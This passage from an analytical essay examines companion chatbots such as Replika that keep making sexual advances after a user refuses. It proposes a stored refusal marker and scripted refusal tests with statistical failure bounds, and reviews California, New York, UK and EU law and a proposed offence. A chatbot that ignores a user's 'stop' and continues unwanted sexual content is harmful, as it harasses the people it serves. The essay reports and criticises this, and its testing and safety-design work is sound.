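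Most of these drawbacks are small because the measures depend on consent. Removing erotic content for everybody is a much greater loss for the people who want it. After Luka did roughly that in 2023, the blogger giovanh (2023) argued that emotional investment had been the app's "core service offering" and that the new filters destroyed it. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a plan to allow erotica for adults by saying "We are not the elected moral police of the world". That is a fair argument for letting adults choose erotica, but it doesn't justify sending it to adults who have refused it.

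### Why a filter can miss persistence

Much moderation software scores one message at a time. The message "Come here, let me hold you" is harmless in a romance the user chose, but is grounds for complaint just after the user has typed "stop". A filter that reads only this message can't distinguish the two cases, and making it stricter would block the message in both. McGlynn and colleagues make a similar point about abuse that builds up gradually, where each message may fall below the filter's threshold even though the conversation as a whole is plainly harmful.

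The software therefore has to keep track of the refusal. One way to do it would be:

1. A classifier checks the user's messages for refusals.
2. When it finds one, the software stores a marker on the account, separately from the conversation.
3. While the marker is there, the software blocks any draft reply that it classes as romantic or sexual and has the model write another.
4. Only the user can remove the marker.

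The separate marker matters because the model may receive only the recent part of a long chat, in which case a "stop" from last week has no effect on its next reply. Replika's software already applies its "romantic" class to messages from both sides, so the main addition would be a class for refusals. A company could start with "no" and "stop", but building the full class would take some work because people also refuse by mentioning a husband or changing the subject.

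### What the companies' documents describe

McGlynn and colleagues found no such mechanism in OpenAI's or Luka's usage policies, terms of service or safety pages. A company might have one without describing it, but would have little reason not to mention it. The finding also fits the view of Afsaneh Razi, who helped study the reviews. Drexel University reports that she thinks Replika's designers probably did not build it to stop when a user withdraws consent.

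Replika's safety page still listed the same classes of message in January 2026. It also mentions a planned "Relationship Bond" score that would reward users for treating the chatbot kindly, but no score for how the chatbot treats users. McGlynn and colleagues date that plan to 2023, so the text is probably about three years old and may describe an older system. Even so, the page is among the safety links that Replika supplied for eSafety's guide to the app.

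The review used the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI revises the Spec fairly often, so a claimant should find the version that was in force when the messages arrived. Under the Spec, every rule and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when they conflict. Child safety rules are at the top level, and nobody can override them. McGlynn and colleagues object that the rules on harassing adults are at a lower level, so a developer or user can override them.

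"Stop" is a user instruction, so a model that follows these rules should normally obey it. But when a business builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, its instructions generally take priority over those of the app's users, and it may have told the model to be flirtatious. An explicit rule that no persona can override a user's refusal of sexual content would be safer.

### Testing whether "stop" works

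A company can test how its chatbot responds to refusals before anyone complains. Testers can write scripts for imaginary users who choose a setting, chat for a while, refuse an advance and then talk about something else for another 50 messages. They count a conversation as a failure if the chatbot sends anything sexual after the refusal.

Suppose that the testers run 300 conversations and none of them fails. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. For 300 conversations, that value is about 1%. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of conversations.)

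| Conversations, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% upper bound) | Failures per million such conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

A system with no failures in 3,000 test conversations could still fail 1,000 times in a million. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. In a test of 300 conversations, one failure instead of none would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

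These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the scripts resemble what real users do. Testers can easily break the first assumption by running ten scripts 30 times each, which produces 300 conversations but tests only ten ways of refusing. If the testers picked those ten at random from all the ways people refuse, the chatbot could pass every time and still mishandle about a quarter of the rest.

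The second assumption is more doubtful. Scripted users tend to refuse clearly and in good English, whereas real people make excuses, joke or go quiet. Real users may also refuse after months of intimacy they once welcomed, while a tester usually starts with a new account. Short scripts miss failures that appear later, as the CompanionSafe tests showed.

Testers should therefore base some scripts on real complaints, include accounts with long histories and repeat the test whenever the model changes. They should also test with users who want erotic content and count how often the app cuts them off, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

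In court, such a test is good evidence of reasonable steps if the company fixed the failures it found. If the company found a dozen failures and released the chatbot without fixing them, the test records will help the claimant.

### Safety duties now in force

Lawmakers have focused on protecting children, preventing suicide and making sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* found a similar emphasis in most American proposals from 2025.

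Most of the duties in California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Companies that offer companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is AI where a user might think it is human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and suicide protocols. These reports won't show how many people complained of sexual messages.

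The law's rule on sexual content protects only minors. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor, or from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Read literally, the rule might not cover a written erotic scene in which the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything.

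SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a harassed adult can claim this only for a breach of the other duties, such as the duty to disclose that the chatbot is AI. California passed more chatbot laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, but these too aim to protect children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

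New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to have a protocol for handling users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which has no rule on sexual advances.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that provide pornography. McGlynn and colleagues explain that Replika is neither of the first two, because its users can't share what it generates with each other and it doesn't provide search results. If it can generate pornography, Luka has to check users' ages, but that doesn't protect adults. The Act probably does cover sites where people publish characters for others to use, but its duties towards adults mainly concern illegal content, so they cover an unwanted advance only if it amounts to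 a crime such as harassment under the 1997 Act. Ofcom does not investigate individual complaints under the Online Safety Act or award compensation.

In early 2026 the government proposed bringing more chatbots within the Act, but again only for illegal content. Anyone relying on the Act should check whether an extension covers their app on the relevant date. Even if one does, it won't help an adult whose complaint falls short of a crime. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, includes a discussion paper on what AI companions could mean for online safety, but the paper imposes no duties. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published the same day, reported that two-thirds of adults also use chatbots, so rules that protect only children leave out many people.

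The EU's AI Act goes a little further. Since August 2026 it has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 it has also banned certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults and depends partly on effect, though most of the techniques it covers have to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. It might apply if sexual teasing led a lonely user to spend his savings on upgrades. It would not apply to advances that merely disgusted him, because they would not have led him to make a harmful decision.

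| Law | Main duties on companion apps | Does it cover sexual harassment of adults? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Disclosure, suicide protocols, limits on sexual content for minors | No |
| New York's companion law | Reminders and suicide protocols | No |
| Online Safety Act, Britain | Dealing with illegal content, on services within its scope | Only if the messages are criminal |
| AI Act, EU | Disclosure, no seriously harmful manipulation | Only if manipulation leads to significant harm |

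### A new crime or a new claim

McGlynn and colleagues would fill this gap in Britain with a crime of dangerous deployment and an attached civil claim. Under their draft, deploying a chatbot is dangerous if there is a "substantial risk" that it will generate certain kinds of content, such as sexual deepfakes, simulated rape, or content that contributes to serious psychological harm to a user. A company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps, and the court could consider its testing, policies, age checks, phased release and later fixes. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. The approach has a precedent in the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures.

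The defence is the best part of the proposal because it gives the company a reason to produce its evidence. Smakman notes that British data protection law entitles users only to general information about how a company processes their data, not to an account of how a chatbot operated in their case. But the proposal is inconsistent about how much the company must show. McGlynn and colleagues write in their explanation that the company need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove, but their draft clause requires the accused to "prove" the defence. The lighter burden is fairer when someone could go to prison.

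The main objection is that the draft is vague about whether to judge the risk in a single conversation or across all of them. A chatbot that ignores one refusal in a thousand is unlikely to do so in any given conversation, but is practically certain to do so somewhere in a million. A regulator could fix this by setting a maximum failure rate for a standard test, though companies would then design their chatbots to pass that test.

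Overblocking is a serious worry for some parts of the draft. The clause on simulated rape has no exception for a novelist, or for a survivor who wants to write about what happened to her, so a company's safest response would be to refuse all such requests. McGlynn and colleagues think there is a good case for restricting such roleplay even between a chatbot and a willing adult. That is a separate argument, which a law against harassment does not need to settle.

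The objection about cost is weaker, at least for testing. A test of 3,000 conversations with 50 replies each needs 150,000 replies, which would cost £1,500 at an assumed penny per reply. Staff to answer complaints cost much more, and that expense would be a burden for small companies. The draft also defines "deploy" to include "create", so it could apply to a hobbyist who builds a chatbot for a few friends.

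The offence is broad, but it fits the "friend" complaint rather badly because humiliation is not usually serious psychological harm. Another clause covers chatbots that help a user commit certain crimes, but when the system itself initiates the harassment, no user commits such a crime. The civil claim would improve on negligence law by allowing damages for anxiety, but only for victims of the kinds of content the draft treats as dangerous.

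A narrower civil claim would work better. A user who had clearly refused sexual content could sue the company if its chatbot continued. The user would not have to identify a harasser or prove an illness, and the company would have to show that it had taken all reasonable steps. "Clearly refused" is much easier to apply than "substantial risk", and the rule would not block anything a willing adult wants. It would not help the women in Grok's pictures, who had no chance to refuse, so they would still need the laws on intimate images.

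Few people would go to court over a claim worth a few hundred pounds. McGlynn and colleagues also propose an Online Safety Commission that could hear individual complaints and order compensation. This would probably help most harassed users more than a new criminal offence would.
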